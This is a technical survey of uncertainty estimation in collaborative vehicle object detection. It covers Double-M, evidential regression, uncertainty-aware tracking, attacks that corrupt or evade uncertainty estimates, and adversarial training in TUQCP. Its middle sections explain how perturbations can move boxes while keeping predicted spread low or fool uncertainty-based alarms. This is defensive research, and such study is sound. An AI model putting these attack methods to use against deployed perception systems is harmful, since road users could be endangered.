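
1. Train the detector, including its covariance output, on all training frames.
2. Form overlapping blocks of consecutive frames, keeping the frames in order within each block.
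3. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, until the sample is about as long as the original data, and continue training on it.
4. Run the updated detector on separate validation scenes and record the residuals, the differences between the true and predicted corner positions.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a set number of times and keep the last network.

Sampling in blocks matters because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. V2X-Sim has five frames per second, so a car at 50 km/h moves less than 3 m between frames. An ordinary bootstrap draws single frames, and a frame it leaves out usually has a close neighbour in the sample, so every sample contains almost the same traffic. Leaving out whole blocks removes entire stretches of a scene, so the detector gets noticeably different data in each round.

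Two matrices come out of this process. $\Sigma_e$ is the covariance of all the residuals, and $\Sigma_a$ is the average of the covariances that the detector predicted on the validation scenes. On the road, the detector runs once, predicts $\hat{\Sigma}$ for each corner and reports

$$\bar{\Sigma} = \Sigma_e + \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_a + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{\Sigma}$$

An example along one axis shows the effect. Let the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3 m and let the average prediction on the validation scenes be 0.2 m. The added output predicts 0.1 m for a nearby car in full view and 0.8 m for a half-hidden one. The combined variances are

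$$0.09 + 0.02 + 0.005 = 0.115 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.09 + 0.02 + 0.32 = 0.43$$

so the detector reports 0.34 m and 0.66 m. The formula pulls both values towards the middle, and with these constants it can never report less than 0.33 m. That floor removes the tiny standard deviations that are so expensive in the NLL.

Su and colleagues call $\Sigma_e$ the epistemic part, but the residuals reflect all sources of error, including sensor noise. The label is therefore imprecise, and the sum probably counts some of the noise twice. The procedure also keeps training the same network from round to round, so the residuals come from successive versions of it rather than from independently trained networks.

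The results on V2X-Sim are below. "Alone" is a single vehicle, "features" is DiscoNet, and "raw data" is early fusion.

| Method | AP at IoU 0.5, alone | AP at IoU 0.7, features | NLL at IoU 0.5, alone | NLL at IoU 0.5, features | NLL at IoU 0.5, raw data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty output | 46.50 | 60.84 | – | – | – |
| Direct modelling | 43.31 | 60.91 | 13.222 | 10.015 | 14.721 |
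| Bootstrap only | 46.64 | 60.98 | 28.130 | 13.794 | 22.958 |
| Double-M | 43.83 | 62.69 | 6.871 | 5.084 | 7.974 |

Double-M roughly halves the NLL of direct modelling for all three detectors. The paper's headline fourfold improvement is over the bootstrap alone on the single-vehicle detector. Its headline 3.04% gain in accuracy is a relative increase, from 60.84 to 62.69, or 1.85 points. Neither direct modelling nor the bootstrap produces that gain alone.

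The single-vehicle detector's AP at IoU 0.5 falls from 46.50 to 43.83. The drop appears with the covariance output, while the bootstrap alone leaves AP at 46.64. This is perhaps because a lone vehicle sees many cars poorly, and the Gaussian loss gives those cars less influence on the predicted positions.

Early fusion finds more cars than DiscoNet but has a worse NLL, so its predicted spread is less reliable. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because NLL is computed over each detector's own matched boxes, and early fusion may match more of the difficult ones.

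Even 5.084 is high. If the coordinates are in metres, a detector with errors of about 1 m in each direction would score below 3 if its reported spread matched those errors. Some boxes must therefore still be much further off than their ellipses indicate. NLL values are also hard to compare between studies. Direct modelling with DiscoNet on V2X-Sim scored 10.015 here and 222 in the tracking study, which used different variables to describe the boxes and separately trained detectors.

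### Predicting the uncertainty of the uncertainty

Evidential regression also needs only one run, and it doesn't need the bootstrap. The network predicts a distribution over the possible means and variances of a coordinate instead of one mean and one variance. This distribution, the Normal-Inverse-Gamma, has four parameters, so the network has four outputs for each coordinate: $\gamma$, $\upsilon$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) derives the estimates from them:

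$$\text{prediction} = \gamma, \qquad \text{aleatoric variance} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha - 1}, \qquad \text{epistemic variance} = \frac{\beta}{\upsilon(\alpha - 1)}$$

The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by $\upsilon$, which works like a count of earlier observations. When $\upsilon$ is large, the network behaves as if it had seen many similar cars, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from noise.

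Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to collaborative detection in *Efficient Collaborative Perception With Integrated Uncertainty Estimation via Evidence Regression*. Their framework, ER-CoPe, predicts the four parameters for each box variable, which avoids repeated inference. They add two loss terms to address the known problems of gradients vanishing where uncertainty is high and evidence shrinking during training. They report state-of-the-art performance on two simulated datasets, OPV2V and V2XSet.

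The split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is the weak point of the approach. With $\alpha = 3$, $\beta = 0.08$ and $\upsilon = 4$, the formulas give an aleatoric standard deviation of 0.2 m and an epistemic one of 0.1 m. With the same $\alpha$ but $\beta = 0.02$ and $\upsilon = 0.25$, the two values swap. But the probability that the model assigns to the observed position depends on $\beta$ and $\upsilon$ only through $\beta(1+\upsilon)/\upsilon$, which is 0.1 in both cases. Both settings therefore fit the training data equally well, and the additional terms in the loss determine which one the model learns.

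*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) cites a related result by Meinert and colleagues, who showed that the optimum of the original training objective is a degenerate distribution. This suggests that the method works in practice only because of how the optimization happens to run. ER-CoPe changes the objective, so the result may not apply to it directly. Still, the total spread from such a detector deserves more trust than its division into two kinds of uncertainty.

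### From a box to a track

Trackers often use a Kalman filter to link successive boxes. The filter predicts where a car should be now from its earlier motion, then corrects the prediction with the new detection. The size of the correction depends on the variance $P$ of the prediction and the variance $\sigma^2$ of the detection:

$$\text{new position} = \text{predicted position} + \frac{P}{P + \sigma^2}\,(\text{detected position} - \text{predicted position})$$

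Standard trackers use one fixed value of $\sigma$ for all detections. MOT-CUP, the tracker in Su and colleagues' study, uses the value that the detector predicts for each box. If the track's predicted position has a standard deviation of 0.5 m and the new box lies 1 m ahead of it, the track moves 0.86 m when the box's $\sigma$ is 0.2 m and only 0.2 m when $\sigma$ is 1 m. A poor box in one frame therefore has little effect on the estimated path of the oncoming car if its $\sigma$ is high.

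The spread also helps match boxes to tracks. SORT, a widely used tracker, pairs them by IoU and can lose a car whose latest box overlaps too little with the expected position. MOT-CUP tries to match the leftover boxes and tracks a second time, using the probability of the track's expected position under the box's distribution. A badly placed box with a wide spread can therefore still be matched to its track.

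On V2X-Sim, this raised HOTA, a combined score for detection, association and localization, from 41.80 to 42.49 with SORT and DiscoNet. In heavily occluded scenes with early fusion, HOTA rose from 29.00 to 30.16. The gains are small and come from ten simulated test scenes. Tracking became about 13% slower on average, though it still ran at hundreds of frames per second.

Before using the standard deviations, MOT-CUP multiplies them by a factor computed from errors on held-out data, which is a form of conformal prediction. With DiscoNet and SORT, the Kalman filter gained the same amount with or without this correction (HOTA 42.23). The second round of matching raised HOTA to 41.98 with the correction and had no effect without it. The filter probably benefits as long as poor boxes get larger standard deviations than good ones, but the matching step compares a score with a fixed threshold, so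 it needs standard deviations of the right size.

### Errors that the spread cannot reflect

Two of the three terms in the Double-M formula, $\Sigma_e$ and $\Sigma_a$, are constants that Su and colleagues compute from unattacked validation data before the car is on the road. Only $\hat{\Sigma}$ can change during an attack, and the formula halves it. In the earlier example, the detector reported a spread of 0.34 m for a car in full view. If an attacker moves that box by 0.5 m and $\hat{\Sigma}$ stays the same, the reported spread remains 0.34 m, and the true position is about 1.5 standard deviations away. If an attack drives $\hat{\Sigma}$ towards zero, the constants keep the reported spread from falling below 0.33 m. TUQCP, the framework in *Uncertainty Quantification for Collaborative Object Detection Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), also exposes the detector to perturbed messages during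 training.

A box's variance also provides no information about a car that the detector misses, so several systems estimate uncertainty for every cell of the map. *Generating Evidential BEV Maps in Continuous Driving Space* (2023) distinguishes places where the detector is unsure from places that no sensor has observed. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *UECP*, train an additional output to predict how sparse the laser points are in each 0.4 m by 0.4 m cell. The road behind the truck then has high uncertainty whether or not the detector finds a car there. When they used this map instead of the detector's own confidence to weight the shared features, AP at IoU 0.7 on the real recordings of DAIR-V2X rose from 48.86 to 54.72 for one existing detector and from 55.56 to 58.93 for another. They attribute the gain to the map's independence from the class scores, since a false detection with a high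 score would otherwise get more weight in the fusion. The map's values are not lengths, though, so a planner cannot turn them into a safety margin in metres.

Hao and colleagues add the uncertainty of the class score, which is highest when the score equals the detection threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, a hidden car that scores 0.27 gets no box, but its cell has an uncertainty of 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a removal attack lowers the score to 0.02, the uncertainty drops to 0.21, and the cell looks much like empty road. The point-density part of their map would still mark the cell as uncertain if the drone had few laser returns from it. But a car in plain view has many returns, so both uncertainty values would be low after the attack.

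## How a perturbation changes the uncertainty estimate

A detector with direct modelling uses separate outputs to compute a box's position and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of that position from the same fused features. It learned to match $\sigma$ to the position error only on the feature maps in the training data, where large errors occurred under recognizable conditions, such as few laser returns or a half-hidden car. A perturbation can move the box without recreating any of these conditions, so $\sigma$ may stay small however far the box moves.

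A linear approximation gives an idea of what it costs the attacker to keep $\sigma$ still. Let $g$ be the gradient of the predicted position with respect to the message, and $h$ the gradient of $\sigma$. A small perturbation $\delta$ moves the box by about $g \cdot \delta$ and changes $\sigma$ by about $h \cdot \delta$. To move the box and leave $\sigma$ alone, the attacker chooses a $\delta$ at right angles to $h$. If the budget limits the length of $\delta$, the largest possible shift is

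$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon,\;\; h \cdot \delta = 0} g \cdot \delta \;=\; \epsilon\, \|g\| \sin\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $g$ and $h$. At 60°, the attacker keeps 87% of the shift that an unrestricted perturbation would achieve. The restriction would protect the ego agent only if the two gradients were nearly parallel. That is unlikely to happen by chance among the thousands of numbers in a feature map, although the two outputs share most of the network, so their gradients may be related.

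An attacker may also lower $\sigma$ without intending to. The Gaussian training loss is smallest when $\sigma$ equals the error's size, so once the error exceeds $\sigma$, the loss rises as $\sigma$ falls. With an error of 2 m and a $\sigma$ of 0.2 m, lowering $\sigma$ by 1% adds about 1 to the loss. PGD on the full training loss therefore pushes the detector towards confident errors. The attacks by Tu and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues use only class scores and box positions, so they do not push $\sigma$ in either direction, and it changes only as a side effect.

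### Four outcomes at the junction

The hidden car is driving straight ahead in the lane beside the truck. Suppose the detector predicts its sideways position with a $\sigma$ of 0.2 m and is off by 0.2 m. An attacker then moves the box until it is 2 m off, so that most of it is in the turning lane and it looks like the next car in the queue behind the truck. The table gives the Gaussian loss for this coordinate and the 90% interval, which extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side.

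| Outcome | Error | $\sigma$ | Loss | 90% interval | Contains the true position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.2 m | 0.2 m | −1.11 | ±0.33 m | Yes |
| Wrong and confident | 2 m | 0.2 m | 48.4 | ±0.33 m | No |
| Wrong and uncertain | 2 m | 2 m | 1.19 | ±3.3 m | Yes |
| Right but uncertain | 0.2 m | 2 m | 0.70 | ±3.3 m | Yes |
| Object missing | – | – | – | – | – |

If the detector is wrong and confident, the interval misses the car, and the turn appears safe to the planner. If it is wrong and uncertain, the interval contains the car but is 6.6 m wide, about the width of two lanes, so a planner that uses it must treat both lanes as occupied. The car waiting to turn then stays put, which is safe, but the detection is nearly useless. An attacker can force the same wait by raising $\sigma$ around a correct box. If the car is missing from the detections, there is no $\sigma$ or loss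 for it.

An evaluation that reports only a rise in NLL does not show whether the boxes moved, the spread widened or the spread shrank. The NLL rises from −1.11 to 1.19 when the error and $\sigma$ both grow from 0.2 m to 2 m. It also reaches 1.19 if the error grows to 0.47 m while $\sigma$ stays at 0.2 m, or if the error stays at 0.2 m while $\sigma$ grows to 3.3 m or shrinks to 0.07 m. The 90% interval contains the car in only two of these four cases.

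The loss of 48.4 might not appear in the results. A box 2 m to the side of a car 2 m wide does not overlap the car, so an NLL computed over boxes matched at IoU 0.5 excludes it. A box with the right size and heading counts as a match only if it is at most 0.67 m off sideways. At a $\sigma$ of 0.2 m, a 0.67 m error gives a loss of 3.9. An attack that moves a box further than this lowers AP by adding one missed car and one false detection, but it does not raise the NLL. The average NLL may even improve if the excluded box was poor before the attack.

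### Uncertainty as an alarm

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, start from the hypothesis that adversarial images lie away from natural images, in regions where the training data barely constrain the model. A good estimate of epistemic uncertainty should be high in those regions, so a threshold on it would detect the attack.

The choice of measure matters. Suppose a classifier with dropout runs $T$ times and outputs class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$. The entropy $H[p] = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$ of their average measures the total uncertainty. The mutual information subtracts the part that is present in every single run:

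$$I = H\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} p_t\Big] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} H[p_t]$$

If every run assigns 50% to a cat and 50% to a dog, the entropy is 0.69 and the mutual information is zero, because all the runs give the same ambiguous prediction. If half the runs assign 90% to a cat and the other half assign 90% to a dog, the entropy is again 0.69 but the mutual information is 0.37.

Smith and Gal tested both measures on photographs of cats and dogs, using a ResNet, a standard image network, with 20 runs per image. They scored each measure by its AUC, the probability that a random attacked image gets a higher uncertainty than a random unattacked one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Against an iterative attack similar to PGD, mutual information had an AUC of 0.73 and entropy 0.07. Measured by entropy, the network was therefore more confident about the attacked image in over 90% of pairs. Smith and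 Gal suspect that the data contain many ambiguous photographs, which have high entropy even without an attack. A detector with an AUC of 0.73 would still miss many attacks or raise frequent false alarms.

In any attack of this kind, mutual information can never exceed the entropy, because the formula only subtracts from the entropy. An attack that makes every run confident in the same wrong class lowers the entropy, which forces the mutual information down too.

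Whether an attack raises or lowers uncertainty seems to depend on how far the attacker pushes. In *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), uncertainty tracked the strength of the attack only in a narrow range, where the perturbation was just beginning to change the prediction. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, saw the same pattern during a single attack: uncertainty rose while the prediction was changing from the correct class to a wrong one, then fell steadily as the attack pushed the image further into the wrong class. An alarm triggered by high uncertainty would therefore catch only attacks that stop at the boundary between classes.

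The best uncertainty measure also depends on the attack. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024), measures of total and aleatoric uncertainty worked best against the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, while epistemic measures worked best against PGD. A defender would therefore have to know the attack in advance to choose the best measure.

An attacker who adapts to an uncertainty-based defence can keep the uncertainty estimate low. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), by Carlini and Wagner, tests a defence that runs a network repeatedly with dropout and rejects an image if the outputs vary too much. On handwritten digits, the defence caught 96% of the examples from two simple attacks, with fewer than 1% false alarms, and 75% of those from a stronger attack. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the average over many dropout runs,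 which makes the runs agree on a wrong class. According to Ledda and colleagues, this bypassed the defence in 98% of cases on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The attack needed an unusually large perturbation, which is a disadvantage on photographs but less of one on feature maps.

Ledda and colleagues also describe an earlier attack that raises the confidence in a wrong class above 95% while keeping the uncertainty at or below its value for the original image. Any uncertainty threshold that accepts the original image will therefore also accept the attacked one.

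### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

An attacker can also corrupt the uncertainty estimate without changing the predictions. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduced such an attack for image classifiers, called ACE ("attack on confidence estimation"). ACE computes how the confidence changes with each pixel, then changes the image in one step to lower the confidence if the prediction is correct and raise it if the prediction is wrong. If the step would change the predicted class, ACE halves it and tries again, up to 15 times. The accuracy stays the same, so monitoring accuracy does not reveal the attack.

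The damage appears when a system acts only on its most confident predictions and hands the rest to a person. Galil and El-Yaniv vary the share of predictions the system accepts, compute the error rate among the accepted predictions at each share, and average these rates. If the confidence values were meaningless, this average would equal the overall error rate. The table shows the average in per cent for ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attacker does not know the target's parameters and computes the gradients on separately trained ResNet50 networks. Budgets are on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

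| Model | Random confidence | No attack | Budget 0.0005 | Budget 0.005 | Budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 24.0 | 7.0 | 14.2 | 43.7 | 45.7 |
| Ensemble of five ResNet50s | 22.4 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 27.9 | 38.1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 28.2 | 9.0 | 10.4 | 23.7 | 31.8 |
| MobileNetV2 with dropout, 30 runs | 28.2 | 9.5 | 10.4 | 21.3 | 27.5 |

An attack with a budget of 0.005, little more than one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale, makes the confidence of ResNet50 considerably worse than random. In a white-box attack on EfficientNet with the same budget, almost all of the 20% most confident predictions were wrong. Such small changes can be enough because the attack only has to change the order of the images by confidence, not push an image over the boundary between two classes.

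One of their tests is directly relevant to detectors with a separate uncertainty output. It used SelectiveNet, a classifier with an additional output for accepting or rejecting its predictions. On CIFAR-10, the version built on the VGG16 network had an error rate of 0.67% among accepted images. Attacking the acceptance output raised this to 7.72%, and attacking the class score raised it to 8.29%. The acceptance output had its own layers but used the same features as the class score, so a perturbation computed for one output also damaged the other.

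Galil and El-Yaniv suggest a version of their attack for regression but do not test it. The attacker would call a prediction wrong if its loss is above the median, then shrink the variance of the wrong predictions and enlarge that of the others. In a collaborative detector, this would give badly placed boxes a small $\sigma$ and well-placed boxes a large one, without changing AP. The attacker needs to know which boxes are wrong, but a malicious agent can approximate the ground truth well with its own detector.

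Ledda and colleagues (2023) attacked uncertainty estimates without using true labels. They distinguished overconfidence attacks, which lower the uncertainty of every input, from underconfidence attacks, which raise it, and implemented the first kind. Their most effective version pushed the average output of all runs towards the class the model already predicted. On CIFAR-10, using PGD with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, accuracy did not decline. At 8/255, the variance between runs fell to about 0.0001 with dropout and about 0.000001 with ensembles of five networks.

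They also mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 images of classes the networks had never seen, and perturbed only the unfamiliar ones. Without the attack, the networks were more uncertain about the unfamiliar images and rejected them first. When the allowed perturbation was large enough, they rejected the familiar images first. If this carries over to object detection in vehicles, an attacker could prevent epistemic uncertainty from flagging an unfamiliar kind of object.

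Ledda and colleagues found ensembles to be the least robust method and dropout the most robust, but Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles harder to attack than a single network, and larger ensembles harder still. The studies used different data, and Galil and El-Yaniv's attack, ACE, takes a single step, while Ledda and colleagues used 150 iterations. Neither ranking is therefore a safe basis for choosing a method for a collaborative detector.

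The paper's last test used semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. With a budget of 2/255, an attack that directly minimized the variance left it high along object edges. Pushing every pixel towards the most common class, usually background, lowered both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty across the whole image. This resembles a removal attack on a bird's-eye-view map, where the most common class is empty road. Erasing the objects also removes the edges where the network would have been uncertain.

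Calibration attacks target the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is correct. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller et al., 2024) describes four such attacks, all by Obadinma, Zhu and Guo. The first raises all confidence values, and the second lowers them. The third follows the same rule as ACE and raises confidence only where the model is wrong. The fourth gives each input a random target confidence, which does less damage but is harder to notice because it leaves a more natural spread of confidence values.

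Suppose a detector outputs 100 boxes, each with a class score of 0.9, and 90 of them contain real cars. An attacker raises the scores of the ten false boxes to 0.99 and lowers the rest to 0.6. With a detection threshold of 0.5, the detector still outputs the same boxes, but the ten false ones now have the highest scores. AP would fall as a result, but it would not fall if the attacker lowered every score and kept their order.

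### Whether adversarial training also protects the uncertainty

Adversarial training computes a perturbation for each training example and trains the model to give the right answer despite it. Obadinma and colleagues adapted it to calibration attacks by training on perturbations that distort the model's confidence. In the journal version of their study (*Pattern Recognition*, 2025), Ledda and colleagues asked whether ordinary adversarial training alone already protected models.

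They first analyse a classifier with two classes. Suppose that inputs of a certain kind belong to class A with probability $z$. Ordinary training leads the model to output $\alpha = z$. In adversarial training, the attacker can lower the probability of the true class by $\beta$, so the expected loss is

$$-z \log(\alpha - \beta) - (1 - z)\log(1 - \alpha - \beta)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

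$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z - 1)$$

With $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the model outputs 0.82 instead of 0.9. Adversarial training pulls the output towards 0.5 and makes the model underconfident. Ledda and colleagues argue that an overconfidence attack then has to reduce the uncertainty by more before it becomes dangerously low. Underconfidence attacks are also harder, because with two classes the entropy is highest at the decision boundary, and adversarial training keeps inputs away from it. The argument assumes that training reaches an equilibrium. Starting from a higher uncertainty also does not limit how far an attack with a given budget can move it, so that has to be measured experimentally.

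For each image, Ledda and colleagues measured the highest and lowest entropy that an attacker could reach with PGD. The table gives the average difference between the two, which is the range the attacker controls. It omits one CIFAR-10 model whose result they consider unreliable because its architecture interferes with gradient-based attacks.

| Models | Budget | Range under the attacker's control | Highest possible entropy |
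|---|---|---|---|
| 14 robust classifiers, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.34–0.92 | 2.30 |
| 8 robust classifiers, ImageNet | 4/255 | 1.35–2.27 | 6.91 |
| Robust segmentation model, Pascal VOC | 8/255 | 0.25 | 3.04 |
| Undefended segmentation model, Pascal VOC | 8/255 | 2.64 | 3.04 |

An attacker can move the uncertainty estimate across almost the entire scale for the undefended segmentation model, but across less than a tenth of it for the robust one. Adversarial training may not account for the whole difference, because the robust model is also much newer and has a different architecture. The classifiers in the table were all adversarially trained, so there are no undefended classifiers to compare them with. For the CIFAR-10 models, an attacker can still move the estimate across between 15% and 40% of the scale.

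A model that resists wrong predictions does not necessarily have stable uncertainty estimates. The CIFAR-10 model with the widest uncertainty range, 0.92, classified 63.89% of attacked images correctly, compared with 52.48% for the model with the narrowest range. In a test with unfamiliar classes, most of the robust models became worse at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones, with the AUC falling from about 0.83 to about 0.66. For the model with the widest range, the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.35, which means that unfamiliar images tended to get lower uncertainty than familiar ones.

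Resistance to overconfidence can also come with underconfidence when there is no attack. One CIFAR-10 model classified 92% of ordinary images correctly with an average confidence of only about 60%. An overconfidence attack reduced the gap between accuracy and confidence from 32 to 24 percentage points, so the model remained underconfident. A ResNet-50 for ImageNet was almost perfectly calibrated without an attack, but under attack its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 28 percentage points. After the attack, 5 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and 4 of the 8 ImageNet models were overconfident. A vehicle using a model as underconfident as the first would keep overly wide margins all the time so that they were adequate during an attack.

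Galil and El-Yaniv had obtained a less favourable result in 2021, when they ran ACE on an adversarially trained model and found no significant protection. The two findings are compatible, because ACE works by reordering the images, which does not require a wide range of entropy. If the attacker can vary an image's entropy over a range of 0.37, as for several of the better CIFAR-10 models, two images whose entropies differ by less than that can typically change places. Adversarial training can therefore limit how far one input's uncertainty moves and still leave the ranking of many inputs open to attack.

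All of this evidence comes from image classification and segmentation, not from 3D or collaborative detectors. Ledda and colleagues list autonomous driving among the areas where their findings might apply, but part of their argument does not carry over to box position. In a classifier, the class and the confidence come from the same probabilities, so an attack that changes the class has to move the prediction through a region of high uncertainty at the decision boundary. A box can shift sideways by any distance without crossing a boundary, and $\sigma$ comes from a separate output that ordinary adversarial training on classes and positions does not constrain. Whether the protection extends to $\sigma$ therefore has to be measured on a detector that predicts $\sigma$, as in the TUQCP experiments with DiscoNet.

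## Adversarial training combined with uncertainty estimation

Tu and colleagues applied adversarial training to V2VNet, the collaborative detector they had attacked, and added the perturbations to the feature maps instead of the sensor data. They found these perturbations easier to recover from than attacks on a single agent, probably because the honest agents still supply correct evidence about the same stretch of road. Accuracy with honest messages rose slightly, although adversarial training usually lowers it.

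That improvement came from training against one malicious agent, whereas training against stronger attacks reduced accuracy on honest messages. Training against a few attackers also only partly protected against larger numbers of them. Tu and colleagues also note that the defender must know the threat model in advance. *Among Us* gives the same reason for preferring a defence that needs no adversarial training. *CP-Guard* (2024), which proposes another way to detect malicious agents, adds that adversarial training requires more computation and generalizes poorly to unseen attacks.

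These experiments on V2VNet measured accuracy but not uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Collaborative Object Detection Under Adversarial Attacks* adds an uncertainty output and trains it on perturbed messages too, in a framework called TUQCP (Trusted Uncertainty Quantification in Collaborative Perception). The paper studies collaboration, attacks and uncertainty in the same experiments. It is a February 2025 preprint, and nobody appears to have published a later version or a replication.

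### From perturbed messages to an interval

TUQCP takes an existing detector and changes its training:

1. For each batch of training frames, choose some of the agents at random and perturb their messages with PGD to raise the classification loss.
2. Run the detector on the honest and perturbed messages together. An added output, the variance head, predicts a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each box variable.
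3. Update the detector and the variance head together on a combined loss.
4. Compute one factor, $\hat{q}$, from the errors on separate validation scenes, and multiply every $\sigma$ by it.

The combined loss is

$$L = w_1 L_{\text{reg}} + w_2 L_{\text{cls}} + w_3 L_{\text{UQ}}$$

$L_{\text{reg}}$ and $L_{\text{cls}}$ are the detector's ordinary losses for position and class. $L_{\text{UQ}}$ is the Gaussian loss from direct modelling, which the researchers call the Kullback–Leibler (KL) loss. Su and colleagues used the Gaussian loss in place of the ordinary position loss, while TUQCP keeps both. A car with a large $\sigma$ therefore still influences the predicted positions through $L_{\text{reg}}$. The size of this influence depends on the weights $w_1$ to $w_3$, which the researchers do not give.

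The last step is conformal prediction. For each validation example, the method divides the error by the predicted standard deviation $\sigma$, then sets $\hat{q}$ so that about 90% of these ratios are at most $\hat{q}$. The interval for a new box is $\hat{y} \pm \hat{q}\sigma$. If 90% of the validation errors are within 2.5 standard deviations, a car with a $\sigma$ of 0.2 m gets an interval of ±0.5 m. $\hat{q}$ stays constant on the road, so this step adds only one multiplication, and the detector runs once per sweep.

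The experiments use V2X-Sim, with 80 scenes for training, 10 for validation and 10 for testing. Two of the six agents are malicious, and the attack uses PGD with 25 steps of size 0.1 and a perturbation budget of 0.5. The attackers know the whole system, including the variance head. The error rate for the intervals is 10%. Computing the perturbation takes roughly 25 additional passes through the network for each training batch, which illustrates the overhead that *CP-Guard* criticizes.

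### Accuracy under attack

The researchers attacked six detectors with and without TUQCP. The six included V2VNet, DiscoNet, When2com, which uses attention to decide which agents should communicate, and CoMamba, which fuses features with a state-space model, a type of network suited to processing long sequences quickly. The table gives AP under attack, and the last column gives the relative gain averaged over the two thresholds.

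| Detector | IoU 0.5, without TUQCP | IoU 0.5, with TUQCP | IoU 0.7, without TUQCP | IoU 0.7, with TUQCP | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2VNet | 28.23 | 51.65 | 24.23 | 44.04 | 82.4% |
| DiscoNet | 25.27 | 47.74 | 23.56 | 42.08 | 83.8% |
| When2com | 17.57 | 29.50 | 16.44 | 27.85 | 68.7% |
| CoMamba | 29.32 | 52.51 | 24.64 | 45.32 | 81.5% |
| Early fusion | 30.09 | 53.61 | 26.75 | 51.72 | 85.8% |
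| Single vehicle | 22.45 | 31.46 | 19.83 | 29.21 | 43.7% |

The headline improvement of 80.41% is the average of the first five gains. Including the single vehicle's gain would lower it to 74.3%. The percentages are large partly because the attacked detectors start from such low scores. For DiscoNet, the gain is 22 points at IoU 0.5, about half of the drop the attack caused.

Still, AP rises in all twelve comparisons, for detectors that fuse data in quite different ways. TUQCP also adds little to a detector, since its variance head copies the structure of the existing position output and it avoids the repeated runs that dropout and ensembles need. A developer could add it to an existing detector without redesigning the fusion.

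The researchers added the components to DiscoNet one at a time:

| Version of DiscoNet | Attack in the test | AP at IoU 0.5 | AP at IoU 0.7 | KL loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 70.84 | 64.43 | – |
| Original | Yes | 25.27 | 23.56 | – |
| With variance head | No | 68.82 | 63.79 | 620 |
| With variance head | Yes | 40.94 | 39.03 | 802 |
| With variance head and adversarial training | Yes | 45.12 | 41.23 | 491 |
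| Full TUQCP | No | 54.48 | 46.61 | 417 |
| Full TUQCP | Yes | 47.74 | 42.08 | 467 |

With only the variance head, the attack raises the KL loss from 620 to 802, so the predicted distributions fit the true positions worse. Full TUQCP has a loss of 467 under attack, which is lower than the loss with only the variance head and no attack. By this measure, training on perturbed messages improves the uncertainty estimates, although the values are so high that they need a closer look.

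### The cost when nobody attacks

Adding TUQCP lowers DiscoNet's unattacked score from 70.84 to 54.48. The variance head accounts for only two of those 16 points. Adversarial training probably causes most of the rest, but there is no unattacked result for the version without conformal prediction to confirm this. The other five detectors also lack unattacked results, so the drop is known only for DiscoNet.

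Whether the protection is worth this cost depends on how often attacks happen. If a share $p$ of frames is under attack, and AP averages roughly in proportion, the three versions score

$$70.84 - 45.57p \;\;(\text{original}), \qquad 68.82 - 27.88p \;\;(\text{variance head}), \qquad 54.48 - 6.74p \;\;(\text{TUQCP})$$

TUQCP has higher average accuracy than the original detector only when more than about 42% of frames are under attack. For the version with just a variance head, the threshold is about 68%. Average accuracy is not the only criterion, because one well-timed attack can cause a collision. But if attacks were expected in half of all frames, there would be good reason to stop using data from neighbouring vehicles.

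The ego agent can always ignore messages from other agents, so a defence should give better detection than a vehicle working alone. Su and colleagues measured an AP of 46.50 at IoU 0.5 and 41.29 at IoU 0.7 for a lone vehicle on V2X-Sim with no attack. DiscoNet with TUQCP reaches 47.74 and 42.08 under attack, which is about the same.

These numbers come from different training runs, so a gap of about one point between them means little. The original DiscoNet scored 66.60 in the earlier study and 70.84 in this one, so a lone vehicle might also score higher under the newer set-up. A lone vehicle scores 49.90 in the V2X-Sim benchmark. Either way, TUQCP reduces the benefit of sharing honest messages. In the study by Su and colleagues, DiscoNet gained 20 points over a lone vehicle, while TUQCP's 54.48 with honest messages is only 8 points above that same baseline.

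The single-vehicle result in the TUQCP experiments can't replace this comparison. A lone vehicle receives no messages, so the perturbation must have altered its own data. A compromised car at the junction can't alter the data of a car that ignores its messages. The missing experiment is to train the single-vehicle detector under the same conditions and test it without an attack.

### Why would a variance head make a detector robust?

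The variance head alone raises AP under attack from 25.27 to 40.94, which is 70% of TUQCP's total gain. Adversarial training then adds 4 points, and the conformal step adds nearly 3.

This result is strange because the attack targets the class scores, which the detector computes without the variance head when it runs. The head can only have affected them during training, by changing the features that all the outputs share. Perhaps learning to predict $\sigma$ produces features that are harder to corrupt. The researchers present the gain as evidence for uncertainty estimation, but two less favourable explanations would account for the same numbers.

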